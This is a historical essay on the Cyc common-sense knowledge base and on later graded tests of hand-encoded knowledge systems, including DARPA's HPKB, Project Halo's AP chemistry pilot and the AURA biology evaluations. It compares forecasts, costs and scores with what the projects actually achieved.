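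With Cyc, the expert would first have to connect each term in the rule to concepts already in the knowledge base. Asking a question in an interview is a kind of querying, which is a kind of communicating and also involves remembering. The entry for communicating includes the constraints that the parties understand each other and want to communicate, and the entry for remembering includes the constraint that the memory is accurate. By negating these constraints, Cyc could produce six ways for the rule to fail. The patient may have misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer or not wanted to tell the truth. The doctor may have misunderstood the reply, misremembered what it meant or not wanted to ask. Cyc could discount the last because doctors provide a service to patients.

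No medical expert had to think of these exceptions. But Lenat and colleagues acknowledged that a fuller knowledge base would generate more and more of them, each less likely than the last. The program would then need to determine which ones deserved attention.

They expected the same knowledge base to reduce the labour of adding to it. Engineers already saved time by copying an existing rule and editing the copy, and a bigger base would be more likely to contain something similar. The entry for patients, for example, could start as a copy of the entry for students, since both are people who receive a service. They also expected analogy to help. If Cyc held many parallels between medicine and warfare, and a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, it could suggest writing a medical version and make most of the substitutions itself.

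For the engineers working on XCON, by contrast, each new rule took more work to add as the rule base grew. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out that a million entries would allow a trillion one-step inferences from pairs of entries. They counted this as a benefit, although in XCON each unwanted interaction between two rules had been a bug that somebody had to find.

### Write by hand first, then let the system read

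Lenat had already tried to get programs to learn on their own. His program AM began with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for exploring them. Its results surprised him hundreds of times, but both AM and its successor, Eurisko, eventually stalled. Lenat blamed the small amount of knowledge they started with. People learn new things by relating them to what they already know, so a program with little knowledge to build on will learn slowly.

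Reading has the same difficulty. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. In *CYC*, a later article for a computing magazine, Lenat (1995) argued that statistics about which words occur together would not settle such questions, but that a program that already knew a few things about police and demonstrators could answer them easily. On this view, a program needs some common sense before it can get more by reading. Language models, which learn from text, later showed that he was wrong about the statistics.

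Lenat's solution was to write the first part by hand. He and Feigenbaum proposed three stages over three decades. In the first, people would slowly enter a broad knowledge base. Once it was large enough, the system would acquire knowledge faster by reading and by taking in databases, with people helping it over the difficult parts. When it had learned everything people already knew, it would continue by doing its own research. They were betting that hand-coding would proceed at a roughly constant rate while learning sped up with knowledge, so learning would eventually become faster than hand-coding.

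The bet also required the crossing point to be within reach. Lenat and Feigenbaum put common knowledge at about a million frames, each an entry listing the properties of one concept. They had three rough estimates. Cyc's plan was for 30,000 encyclopedia articles at 30 frames each, or 900,000 frames. A Japanese dictionary project had 200,000 words and needed a frame for each word in each of a few languages. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, assumed that people form four long-term memories an hour, which comes to 800,000 over the roughly 200,000 hours from birth to age 21.

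Each estimate multiplies one guess by another, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because memories, words and frames are different things. The authors also guessed that 20 to 50 percent of the million would be enough. They reasoned that if a listener has a 30 percent chance of knowing the thing a speaker uses as an analogy, the listener knows about 30 percent of what people draw analogies from. This assumes that useful analogies are spread evenly over everything people know, an assumption the authors said they made because they lacked data.

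### The plan of 1985

Later accounts disagree about how much work Lenat originally expected, partly because they mix estimates from different years. The 1985 article divides the job into two phases. In the first, the researchers would encode about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, choosing articles as different as possible. In the second, from 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 lightly trained people would enter the remaining 99 percent, about 30,000 articles, by copying and editing. Someone entering the article on Britannia metal, for instance, would copy the entry for pewter and change whatever was different.

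For each of the first 400 articles, the team followed a fixed procedure. They encoded what the article stated and moved each fact up to the most general concept for which it held. They then wrote down what a reader would already need to know to understand the article, and what the reader would fill in between sentences. Finally, they collected questions that anyone who had read it should be able to answer, and added knowledge until Cyc answered them.

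The first article the team tried was three sentences long and about coke, the fuel. It described coke as hard, gray and porous. Coke is softer than diamond, so the team had to decide what it was hard compared with, and they settled on other solid fuels. They also wrote down about ten general facts that the article had left out. One was that people run industrial processes because the products are worth more than the materials that go in, which a reader needs to know to understand why anyone turns coal into coke.

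The effort estimate covers only the second phase. Lenat and colleagues assumed that a data enterer could finish one paragraph a day, and most of the 30,000 articles were a single paragraph long. They estimated a total of about 150 person-years, or 30 people working for five years, which implies 200 working days a year. The estimate excludes the much slower work the researchers would do themselves, entering the first 1 percent of the articles and the first half of the common sense. Two years later, Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that the whole knowledge base would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade.

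The 1985 paper sets out the progress the team expected and what would count as failure. The team expected Cyc to have about 10,000 frames, half of them for common sense, after 400 articles had been encoded. In the autumn of 1985 each new article required dozens of new common-sense frames, but they expected this to level off at one new frame for every ten articles once a few thousand articles had been encoded. If they could not encode one example of each type of article within a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project". Failing to make good use of the data enterers could also be fatal to the project.

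### What writers leave out

Another founder of AI, John McCarthy, gave the team two sentences to consider: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Any reader assumes that Wellington outlived Napoleon and had heard of his death, though neither sentence states this.

The team set out to list what a program would need to draw the same conclusions. People react to an event only if they are aware of it and interested in it. They have to be alive to be aware of it, and people live for one continuous stretch of time, so Wellington was still alive when Napoleon died. To explain why the news would have reached him, the team added that the deaths of famous people, unlike the death of someone like Napoleon's barber, are widely reported, especially to their friends and enemies, and that European countries had been in regular communication for centuries.

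The team then asked why people pass news along, and answered that listeners are curious and speakers like to seem important. This led them to build a hierarchy of human goals, with survival of the species, survival of the individual and emotional well-being at the top. They called it incomplete and naive, but it helped explain several other gaps between sentences. The explanations could have continued indefinitely, as Clancey found when he tried to explain the tetracycline rule, but the team reported that in practice they soon reached basic facts about motives, economics and everyday physics.

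Such exercises changed the project's aim. In 1985 the team still measured progress by the number of encyclopedia articles encoded. By 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum considered the facts stated in an article much less important than those its writer had assumed. In 1995 Lenat described the work as automating "the white space in documents". His examples of Cyc's contents were statements no encyclopedia would print, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

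This was a sensible change, because a machine can look up Napoleon's date of death but not the fact that dead people don't hear news. It also removed the project's best measure of progress, because an encyclopedia has a known number of articles, but nobody has a list of everything that writers leave out.

### From frames to CycL

English sentences were hard to enter in the knowledge base even when their meaning seemed obvious. The team found six possible meanings for "Grebes have small wings", each of which needed a different kind of entry. The wings might be short in centimetres, for example, or short compared with the bird's other parts. In the source article, the sentence meant that grebes have smaller wings for their body size than other water birds do.

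At first Cyc stored knowledge in frames. A frame works well for a fact such as "coke is gray", which links one thing to one property. It is awkward for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which links three things, and for statements about what somebody believes or wants. The team therefore moved to a more expressive language based on predicate calculus, the standard notation of mathematical logic. People write Cyc's assertions in this language, called CycL.

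One of Lenat's examples of common sense is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. In a simplified version of CycL, with invented names, the part about hearts looks like this:

```
(implies
  (and (isa ?P Person)
       (heartOf ?P ?H)
       (facing ?V ?P))
  (not (canSee ?V ?H)))
```

The words beginning with question marks are variables. The rule applies to any person ?P with a heart ?H and any viewer ?V who is facing that person, and it concludes that the viewer can't see the heart. Suppose the knowledge base also contains three facts:

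```
(isa Maria Person)
(heartOf Maria Heart1)
(facing Paul Maria)
```

The inference engine matches ?P to Maria, ?H to Heart1 and ?V to Paul. All three conditions hold, so it derives `(not (canSee Paul Heart1))`.

But Paul is a surgeon, and somebody adds the facts that Operation7 is open-heart surgery, that Maria is the patient and that Paul is operating. The knowledge base has a second rule for this situation:

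```
(implies
  (and (isa ?S OpenHeartSurgery)
       (patientOf ?S ?P)
       (surgeonOf ?S ?V)
       (heartOf ?P ?H))
  (canSee ?V ?H))
```

This rule gives `(canSee Paul Heart1)`, which contradicts the first conclusion. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. Cyc avoided this problem by treating almost every assertion as a default, to be accepted unless there was a better argument against it. It collected the arguments for and against a conclusion and compared them. In this example, another assertion about the two rules states that the surgery rule takes precedence, so Cyc drops its first conclusion and accepts that Paul can see the heart. If somebody deletes the facts about the operation, Cyc returns to the first conclusion.

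The team originally gave each assertion a numerical certainty factor, as in MYCIN. Lenat explained that nobody really knows such numbers, and that people end up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another. This became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc kept numbers only where there were real statistics, and otherwise used statements such as "this assertion is less likely than that one". These are easier to check, because a person can judge whether one rule should override another without having to interpret a number.

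Defaults still leave gaps in coverage. A technician taking an X-ray can see the outline of a patient's heart, but unless someone has written that exception, Cyc will conclude that the technician can't, just as it would for anyone else facing the patient. General knowledge lets a program handle more of the cases its builders did not foresee, but the general rules also have unforeseen exceptions.

### Contexts and specialised reasoners

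Many everyday statements hold only in certain circumstances. The statement that you can see people's noses is false in total darkness, and the statement that vampires don't exist is false in some novels. Cyc's team at first tried to word all assertions so that they would be true everywhere, and put them in one large pool. They later assigned each assertion to one or more explicit contexts, which they also called microtheories. The assertions in a microtheory share assumptions, such as that the people involved are sighted adults and there is enough light. Assertions within a microtheory must be consistent, but two microtheories can contradict one another.

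An assertion can move from one microtheory to another if its assumptions move with it. When the rule about noses moves into a microtheory about camping at night, for example, it must include the condition that there is enough light. By 1995 Cyc had hundreds of long-lived microtheories. Some covered broad subjects such as substances or events in time, and others covered weddings, camping trips or supermarket shopping.

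Microtheories limited the possible conflicts much as XCON's subtasks did. Dividing a million assertions evenly among 500 microtheories would leave only about 0.2 percent of all pairs that have to agree. Real microtheories are less tidy because they differ in size and inherit assertions from one another. But the team no longer had to make the whole knowledge base consistent, which Lenat and Feigenbaum had doubted was possible. They pointed out that physics advanced for decades with contradictory models of light as a wave and as a particle.

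The team also used microtheories to avoid old philosophical problems. They wrote several limited theories of time that together covered the common cases, rather than looking for a single correct one. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, an editorial for the journal *Machine Learning*, Lenat (1989) mentions 50 relations between pieces of time that his colleague R. V. Guha had worked out. Cyc could not easily reason about exotic mathematical sets of moments between three and four o'clock, but Lenat pointed out that most people cannot either.

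An expressive language makes reasoning slow, because a general method has to try a huge number of ways to combine the assertions. The team therefore separated what Cyc knows from how it reasons. People wrote in CycL, which Lenat called the epistemological level, without worrying about speed. Underneath, at the heuristic level, the program stored the same knowledge in special forms and passed each question to a reasoner designed for that type of question. In 1989 it had about two dozen of these reasoners.

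One of them handled inheritance. If surgeons are doctors and doctors are people, a program can follow the links from surgeon to person directly, without searching through the rules. A single general rule could also replace many specific ones. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, and the team wrote a rule that two occupations are likely to be independent unless one is a type of the other. They then added about a thousand assertions of the form "surgeons are doctors". This saved the team from writing a million assertions such as "surgeons are rarely masons".

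Cyc's designers gave up completeness to gain speed and expressiveness. The engine was not guaranteed to find every conclusion that followed from the assertions, so Cyc could fail on a question even when somebody had entered all the necessary knowledge. When an answer was wrong or missing, someone had to work out whether the knowledge was absent or the engine had failed to combine it.

### The forecasts and the figures

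In his 1989 editorial, Lenat reported that Cyc had about half a million entries. He expected that number to grow tenfold by mid-1990 and tenfold again by the end of 1994. Around then, he predicted, it would become more efficient to let the system learn mostly on its own and from online texts. He gave a tongue-in-cheek date for this of September 1, 1994, ten years after the project began. He also reported that new facts were taking less and less work to enter because the basic concepts had begun to settle. The editorial doesn't say how long entries took, so readers can't judge the size of this effect.

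| Published | Size reported | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | None | About 30,000 articles entered between 1988 and 1993 |
| 1987 | None | Under a million frames needed, in about a decade |
| 1989 | About 500,000 entries | 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994, then mostly automatic learning |
| 1995 | About 1 million hand-written assertions and 100,000 concepts | Learning and language understanding to advance greatly within ten years |

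The 1995 total was about a fiftieth of what Lenat had forecast for the end of 1994. The comparison is rough because an entry in 1989 was not the same as an assertion in 1995, and because the total leaves out millions of further assertions that Cyc had derived and stored. Lenat argued that the exact number was a distraction, since a good general rule makes thousands of specific ones unnecessary. His argument is reasonable, as the example of the occupations shows, but he had used the number of entries himself to predict when the system would start to learn.

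The date when reading would take over from entering knowledge by hand had also slipped. In 1995, a year after the date he had joked about, Lenat wrote that Cyc was "moving toward the transition point" where it could support learning and language understanding. He gave no measurement of how much Cyc could learn from a text without help.

The project had less labour than the early plans assumed. By Lenat's count, Cyc had taken 100 person-years since 1984, half of the 1987 estimate. That averages about nine people, whereas the plan had called for 10 to 50 data enterers from 1988 in addition to the researchers. At 2,000 hours a year, it comes to 12 minutes for each hand-written assertion, including time spent redesigning the language. PUFF's rules had each taken up to 15 hours of engineering. An assertion such as "surgeons are doctors" is much simpler than a rule for diagnosing emphysema, but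 the figure suggests that typing speed did not hold Cyc back. The number of assertions it would need was uncertain.

Lenat's 1995 article lists many possible uses, most of which the team had not yet started on, but at least two prototypes were working. One filled in a table by working out what the user meant by the column headings and finding the contents in various databases. The other looked for violations of common sense in a company's records, such as employees hired before they were born or listed as their own emergency contacts. Both were useful, but a programmer could write checks for the most common errors without a million assertions. Cyc's advantage would have to come from catching errors nobody had thought to check for, and the article does not report how many of those it caught.

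### The critics

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, objected to the theory behind the project in a 1991 essay, "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia". He argued that Lenat and Feigenbaum had jumped from broad intuitions to detailed building plans and skipped the theory that should connect them. In particular, they had not explained what makes a symbol inside the machine mean anything. Smith thought that meaning depends on how a system uses its symbols and on its place in the world, which a store of descriptions can't supply.

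Lenat had criticized expert systems by pointing out that the interview rule was only F083 and F002 to the program. Someone could replace every name in Cyc with a code in the same way, though Cyc's codes would have many more connections. The 1985 article acknowledges this and describes the entries as nothing more than their connections to one another. Lenat thought that enough connections amounted to understanding, whereas Smith thought that a network of symbols that never interacts with hearts or noses is not about them, however large it grows.

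The 1987 paper already contained much of Lenat and Feigenbaum's answer. They thought AI had plenty of theories and too few large experiments, and that the way to learn what a million entries could do was to write them. Cyc would need descriptions of seeing and feeling detailed enough to let it reason about people who do both, but it would not need to see or feel itself. In his 1989 editorial, Lenat also considered the alternative of building a machine with a body and the right instincts, letting it bump into walls and sending it to kindergarten. He preferred to start from written knowledge, and expected a system with enough of it to be teachable in the usual ways. The disagreement was partly practical, because a program may give useful answers about hearts whether or not its symbols have meaning in Smith's sense.

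Other critics wanted to know what was in Cyc and how well it worked. Lenat and Guha published a long book on the project in 1990, and in 1993 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed a set of reviews with their reply. Davis (2016), a computer scientist who works on common-sense reasoning, notes in *Evaluating CYC* that the jacket of the 1990 book credited Lenat and Guha with the second edition of an *Ontological Engineer's Handbook*, dated 1997. They explained in their reply that the handbook, which never appeared in any edition, was a joke by the publisher, but they thought the field needed exactly such a book.

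Davis found the 1990 book hard to read and complained that it covered Cyc's architecture more than its contents. In 2016, he was also astonished by how few examples of Cyc's reasoning the project had published, and he judged that most of the field considered Cyc an elaborate failure. Most of the examples combined facts about categories with simple limits on what can go with what. Davis thought a list of correct inferences would also need variations on each example, to show that irrelevant rules did not interfere with Cyc's reasoning. He thought preventing such interference was probably harder than having enough rules.

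He also explained why an outsider could not easily test Cyc. People had written its assertions by hand, so nearly all of them were presumably true, and checking a random sample would reveal little. The important question was how much was missing, but measuring that requires some idea of everything common sense should include, which nobody has. Cyc also had no single task on which testers could score it, and it was hard to use without its builders' help.

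Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, questioned Cyc in a short session in 1994. Stanford Magazine calls him one of the few independent experts to have done so, and reports his view that its knowledge and reasoning fell short of what had been claimed. According to *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, an online post by a reader of Pratt's report, the session covered hardly any of the questions he had prepared, and Cyc seemed to cover less than a third of what Lenat's optimistic accounts had led him to expect. *CYC: Building HAL*, a web page on the project's history, says Pratt was impressed by Cyc as an experiment but found it rather unstable and limited to a narrow range of behaviour.

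According to the post, shortly before the visit the team had removed redundant entries, cutting the knowledge base to a quarter of its size. The post also gives the later total of 1.4 million assertions as three times what Pratt saw, which implies that he questioned a system with fewer than half a million. The cut supports Lenat's point that the count is a poor measure of coverage. It also makes his earlier counts harder to interpret, because up to three quarters of the entries may have added nothing.

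One short session can't measure the coverage of a system meant to know about everything, and Pratt may have happened to ask about weak areas. But common sense was supposed to help Cyc with questions its builders had not prepared for, and Pratt brought questions of that kind. Lenat had also forecast that Cyc would be about ready to learn on its own by the year Pratt visited.

Lenat ended his 1995 article by asking whether Cyc was necessary, or whether users could get nearly as far with something simpler that lacked common sense. He wrote, "Nobody knows", and expected experiments to settle the question.

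## Hand-encoded knowledge put to priced and graded tests, 1997 to 2013

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, soon paid for experiments of the kind Lenat wanted. Its High Performance Knowledge Bases programme had $34 million for three years, ending in 1999, and more than 15 universities, laboratories and companies took part. They sought ways to quickly build knowledge bases of about a million axioms, which are rules or facts in logical notation, like Cyc's assertions. Outside examiners set the problems and marked the answers.

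### A crisis in the Persian Gulf and a broken bridge

In one problem, Saudi Arabia and Iran are fighting, and Iran may close the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. An analyst asks, for example, what risks Iran would face by closing it. The examiners published about 100 sample questions in advance, along with fill-in-the-blank templates that could generate billions more, so that nobody could prepare every answer. They marked the explanations and the cited sources as well as the answers.

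Two teams competed in June 1998. The software company Teknowledge built its system on Cyc. A team led by the contractor SAIC combined several knowledge bases and took only the most general concepts from Cyc. On the first batch of about 110 new questions, roughly 60 percent of each system's answers were fully correct. Four days of repairs raised this to about 70 percent on the same questions, but the figure was about 60 percent again on a fresh batch. Teknowledge's system answered more questions than SAIC's in every batch, and in the later batches a larger share of its answers were right.

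This is some evidence that broad knowledge helps with broad questions. But Cyc had 13 years of work behind it, while SAIC's team was joining separate systems. Teknowledge and Cycorp, the company that had taken over Cyc, also added about 80,000 assertions to Cyc for this problem alone.

Another problem was to work out how an army would get past a bombed bridge or blocked tunnel, and how long it would take. Cyc's general concepts saved some labour, since a single rule, that you must have control over a device to use it, covered bulldozers, mine ploughs and vehicles for clearing rubble. But the two planning programs built on Cyc did worse overall than programs from the University of Southern California (USC) and George Mason University, which the examiners judged to be at an expert level.

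The George Mason team raised its coverage of the problem from about 40 to about 80 percent in two weeks. Its knowledge base grew from 11,841 to 20,324 simple facts, or about 600 a day, with almost no loss of accuracy. The 80,000 assertions added to Cyc in the programme's first year come to about 320 per working day, although automated processes wrote some of them. At these rates a million axioms no longer looked out of reach. But the USC team warned that the number of connections between pieces of knowledge grows faster than coverage does, a difficulty XCON's engineers had already met. For instance, once an army can clear mines, it has new ways to ford a river, so the rules about fording have to change.

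Reusing old knowledge was supposed to make new knowledge bases cheaper to build. *Using Prior Knowledge* (Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues, 2000) examined an attempt to do this with roughly 3,000 general terms derived from Cyc. SAIC's software could not read Cyc's language, so its partners had to write a translator and then rework many of the definitions. Cyc might treat "mother" as a relation between two people, for example, while their reasoning program worked faster if "mother of Paul" named a person. Measurements from the first year showed that some kinds of existing knowledge were much more useful than others.

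DARPA's next programme, Rapid Knowledge Formation, tried to let biologists and other specialists enter knowledge without a knowledge engineer. Its tests used about ten pages of a biology textbook and questions written for the purpose, so there was no outside standard to compare the scores with.

### Seventy pages of chemistry

Project Halo provided such a standard. Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer new questions across the sciences and explain its answers. The project began in 2002 with a six-month pilot based on the Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry exam, which American high school students take for college credit.

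Vulcan chose 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook that covered chemical quantities, reactions in water and equilibrium. It avoided physics because physics questions depend too much on diagrams. Three teams received similar funding and had four months to encode the material. One team was SRI International, a research institute in California, working with the University of Texas at Austin and Boeing. The other two were Cycorp and the German company Ontoprise. Vulcan privately meant the test to be hard enough to expose the technology's weaknesses.

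After four months, Vulcan locked the three systems away on its own computers and released an exam of 100 questions that the teams had never seen. According to *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, a web page by the UT-Austin group, a chemistry professor with long experience of AP tests wrote the exam. None of the systems could read English, so each team had two weeks to translate the questions into its own formal language. A committee checked the translations for help that the English did not give. A translation broke the rules if a student who knew both languages could learn more from it than from the English version.

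*A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2004) shows how SRI's system answered a multiple-choice question about mixing solutions of nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide. Both substances are ionic compounds, made of positive and negative ions, so the system classified the reaction as one in which the two compounds exchange ions. It could then apply a rule that paired the positive ion of each compound with the negative ion of the other, which gave nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate. Next, it found in an encoded table that nickel hydroxide does not dissolve in water. A product that does not dissolve is a precipitate, so the system chose the answer "Nickel hydroxide will precipitate."

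Nobody had written a rule for this question, so the system had to combine general laws in an order its builders had not planned. Most early expert systems, by contrast, answered only one or two types of question.

### The scores

Three chemistry professors graded every answer twice, once for correctness and once for its justification. The exam had 168 parts, each worth up to one point on each scale. Half the questions were multiple choice, a quarter asked for detailed answers, mostly calculations, and a quarter were free-form questions that Vulcan had designed to go somewhat beyond the syllabus. The averages over the three graders, as Barker and colleagues report them, were:

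| System and part of the exam | Correctness | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| SRI, multiple choice | 70% | 51% |
| SRI, detailed answers | 42% | 34% |
| SRI, free-form | 35% | 22% |
| SRI, whole exam | 49% | 36% |
| Ontoprise, whole exam | 44% | 32% |
| Cycorp, whole exam | 37% | 24% |

A score of 49 percent corresponds to a 3 on the AP's five-point scale, which earns credit at some good universities. Students averaged 2.82. Vulcan treated anything over about 40 percent as comparable to a 3 and described all three systems as close to the human average, though Cycorp's scored 37 percent.

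The comparison with students is loose. The exam covered only part of the AP syllabus, and wrong answers carried no penalty. Students also have to read the questions themselves, and understanding a question is often a large part of answering it. But AP students do not have to justify each answer, and they get far more than four months to learn the subject.

Vulcan estimated the cost at about $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for each team. At that price, encoding a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million. Barker and colleagues put the work on SRI's knowledge base at 28 person-months. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 4,700 hours, or 67 hours a page. INTERNIST-1 had taken about 60 hours for each disease. SRI's work produced about 150 laws and 65 terms, and a single law could need as many as 40 rules. Only 10 to 20 percent of the finished knowledge base came from SRI's existing library, although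 the team expected to reuse much of the new general material in other fields.

### Sixteen pages to justify one answer

MYCIN had answered "why" questions by printing the rules it used. The Halo teams knew from such programs that a full list of reasoning steps was hard to follow, so each tried to produce more readable explanations.

For each important rule, SRI's engineers wrote an English sentence to introduce it, another to state its result, and a list of the facts that the justification should explain next. The graders liked these justifications best. But the engineers had to write many rules twice, once in logic and once in English, and the software had no way to check that the two versions agreed. The listed facts could also differ from the ones the rule had used. If somebody corrected a formula and forgot to change the sentence, the justification would describe the old formula while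 the answer came from the new one. Ontoprise also used handwritten sentences, but a second program selected them by reading a log of the rules that had fired.

Cyc could already turn any step of its reasoning into English, so Cycorp did not need to write a separate sentence for each rule. Its engineers worked mostly on filters to remove trivial steps, but the filters removed too little. Some justifications ran to more than 16 pages, while one grader thought no question on the exam needed more than half a page. Calculations were the worst because Cyc wrote out every step of the arithmetic. The graders rarely found mistakes in these justifications. A typical comment was "calculations are correct but once again buried".

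A complete justification could therefore be correct and still not help a chemist see why the answer was right. Someone who had to read 16 pages for each decision would probably stop checking after a few decisions. SRI's short versions were much easier to use, but a reader had to trust that the engineers had kept the English consistent with the logic.

The difference looks smaller in the marks than in the 16 pages. Graders seldom gave credit for justifying a wrong answer, so a system with fewer correct answers was bound to get fewer justification marks too. SRI and Ontoprise each earned about 73 justification points for every 100 correctness points, and Cycorp earned about 65. Most of Cycorp's shortfall in justification marks thus came from its wrong answers. The graders also had no agreed standard for judging text that repeated itself in ways no student would. According to UT-Austin's page,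 nobody coordinated their grading, though all three graders ranked SRI's system first.

### Why Cyc's extra knowledge did not help

Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as SRI's or Ontoprise's. Vulcan had expected this to help most with the free-form questions, some of which needed a little common sense. But SRI did clearly better than Cycorp on those questions, and Ontoprise, which had started with no general knowledge, beat Cycorp overall.

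Part of the reason was exam technique. If Cyc could not prove any of the five options in a multiple-choice question, it tried to rule out the wrong ones. Sometimes this left two or more options, and the graders gave such answers no credit. Cycorp scored just over 50 percent on this part of the exam, compared with about 70 percent for the other two teams. On the detailed questions, where this could not happen, it scored slightly higher than both.

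SRI also had four chemists, who condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page list of laws and terms before anyone encoded them. Cycorp and Ontoprise relied on knowledge engineers who learned the chemistry as they went. Both later said they would use chemists if they did it again.

The exam may also have required little common sense. Lenat had argued that a program needs common sense to understand what people say and to notice when a specialised rule doesn't apply. In the pilot, people interpreted the questions when they translated them, and Vulcan had picked a fairly self-contained subject. The questions about the Persian Gulf ranged much more widely, and the system built on Cyc did better on them. Neither test compared Cyc with a version that lacked the general knowledge, so neither can show how much that knowledge contributed.

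Cyc was clearly the slowest of the three systems. It took over 12 hours to work through the exam, including a crash, compared with about 5 hours for SRI's system and 2 for Ontoprise's. After all three teams had improved their software, Ontoprise's system needed 9 minutes, SRI's a little over half an hour, and Cyc 27 hours.

### Where the points went

The teams and Vulcan assigned every lost point to a category of failure they had agreed on beforehand. In *Towards a Quantitative Platform Independent Analysis of Knowledge Systems*, Friedland, Allen and colleagues (2004) present these categories as a shared way to compare different systems, but acknowledge that the categories were not yet precise enough.

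Many failures occurred because the engineers did not know chemistry. SRI's engineers wrote that only positive ions can be Lewis acids, which any chemist would have recognised as false. They also assumed that every question about an ionic equation concerned substances dissolved in water, an example of brittleness because the assumption failed when an exam question involved a chemical heated to 300°C.

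All three systems failed to answer other questions even though their knowledge bases contained the necessary chemistry. One asked for the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of the formula. The systems had separate concepts for the two numbers but no method for describing how concepts differ.

Another question gave a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and asked for its pH, which should be below 7 for an acid. The usual shortcut estimates the concentration of hydrogen ions from the acid's strength (1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰) and its concentration (10⁻⁵):

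√(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵) = 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, so pH = −log₁₀(3.6 × 10⁻⁸) = 7.4

The systems then had to say whether this was acceptable and, if not, what had gone wrong. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions from the water, which outnumber those from the phenol in such a weak solution. To answer, a system would need information about when its method stops working. The teams had encoded the method without the reasons for trusting it, as MYCIN's builders had done with the tetracycline rule.

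### Scientists write the knowledge themselves

Engineers' ignorance of the subject seemed to have caused many errors, so in 2004 Vulcan began a second phase to build tools that would let scientists do the encoding instead. It chose a system called AURA, from the same group of SRI, Texas and Boeing. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes how AURA worked for biology, chemistry and physics.

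A biologist encoding a paragraph about cells first underlined the important words, and AURA suggested matching concepts from its library. The biologist then drew a diagram linking "cell" to "ribosome" and "chromosome" with relations chosen from a fixed list, such as "has part". AURA turned the diagram into logic. The biologist could also mark a link as sufficient for a definition, so that AURA would classify any cell with a nucleus as eukaryotic (the kind found in plants and animals). When the diagram left out details, AURA inferred which parts were the same thing. The developers found that these inferences were rarely wrong.

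A different person asked the questions, in a simplified English that AURA could parse. One exam question described a cell seen through an electron microscope, with a cell wall, a nucleus and a large central vacuole, and asked which of four types it was. The user had to leave out the microscope, say in a plain sentence that the cell had those three parts, and ask about each type separately. AURA then applied the rule about the nucleus and confirmed that the cell was eukaryotic.

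The research company BBN ran the evaluation in 2008 and 2009, on 44 pages of biology, 67 of chemistry and 78 of physics. Scientists who had worked with AURA's developers for months built one knowledge base for each subject. Each knowledge base answered between 70 and 80 percent of the questions that had been available for practice. On all the new questions, the biology score fell to 47 percent and the chemistry score to 18 percent, with physics in between. The chemist had fitted the knowledge base too closely to the practice questions, and AURA had no way to enter the step-by-step procedures that some chemistry questions required.

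BBN also tested newcomers, mostly graduate students with 20 hours of training. The test used 50 new questions per subject, suited to AURA's abilities, so the scores are higher than they would be on a full exam. One of the better biology students scored only 21 percent after about 120 hours of encoding, and 60 percent after another 180 hours. The experienced biologist had scored 76 percent after about 600 hours, and scored 60 percent when given only 120 hours to encode the same material again. The student evidently spent a good part of the time learning to encode.

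The best result came from three biologists in India, trained by people outside the development team. They divided the work among themselves and spent about 360 hours in total, roughly as long as three of the newcomers combined. Their knowledge base answered 75 percent of all the new biology questions, compared with 47 percent for the experienced biologist's. Gunning and colleagues were cautious about this comparison because the working conditions differed.

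That is about 8 hours a page, compared with 67 in the pilot. The actual saving is smaller than these figures suggest, because the 8 hours exclude the years spent building AURA and its library, and the biology pages needed fewer calculations than the chemistry pages.

The people asking the questions also affected the scores. They knew the correct answers, so they could tell when a rewording had worked. Some simplified a question so far that AURA no longer had to make all the inferences the original required, and newcomers who did this got higher scores than the experts. Gunning and colleagues regarded the results as an upper limit for ordinary users. AURA also relied on users to supply common-sense context, especially in physics, and somebody had to put every diagram into words or logic.

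Vulcan decided to continue with biology, where AURA had done best, and planned an electronic textbook that could answer readers' questions. By about 2013 the work had produced KB_Bio_101, a biology knowledge base with more than 6,000 classes and several hundred thousand rules. *Large Object Oriented Knowledge Bases* describes how the knowledge base was released free for research and translated into several standard logical languages so that other groups could test their reasoning engines on it.

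## Cyc from 1995 to 2026: growth, cost and evidence of use

At the end of 1994 Lenat moved Cyc out of the MCC consortium and into a new company, Cycorp, which had to support itself. By 2005 about half of its revenue came from US government agencies and the rest from companies. Lenat admitted that perhaps only half of this funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go. Cycorp published little about its work after that. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), by Yuxi Liu, an outsider, gives the fullest account, drawing on talks, press reports, archived web pages and former employees' comments.

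### Asking the public for help

In 2001 Cyc had about 1.5 million assertions, and Lenat hoped that volunteers on the internet would soon add them much faster than his staff could. He forecast 10 million new assertions in 2002 and a total of 100 million by 2007, roughly what he thought a typical person knows. He expected that by about 2011 Cyc would have read everything people had written down and would have to run its own experiments to learn more.

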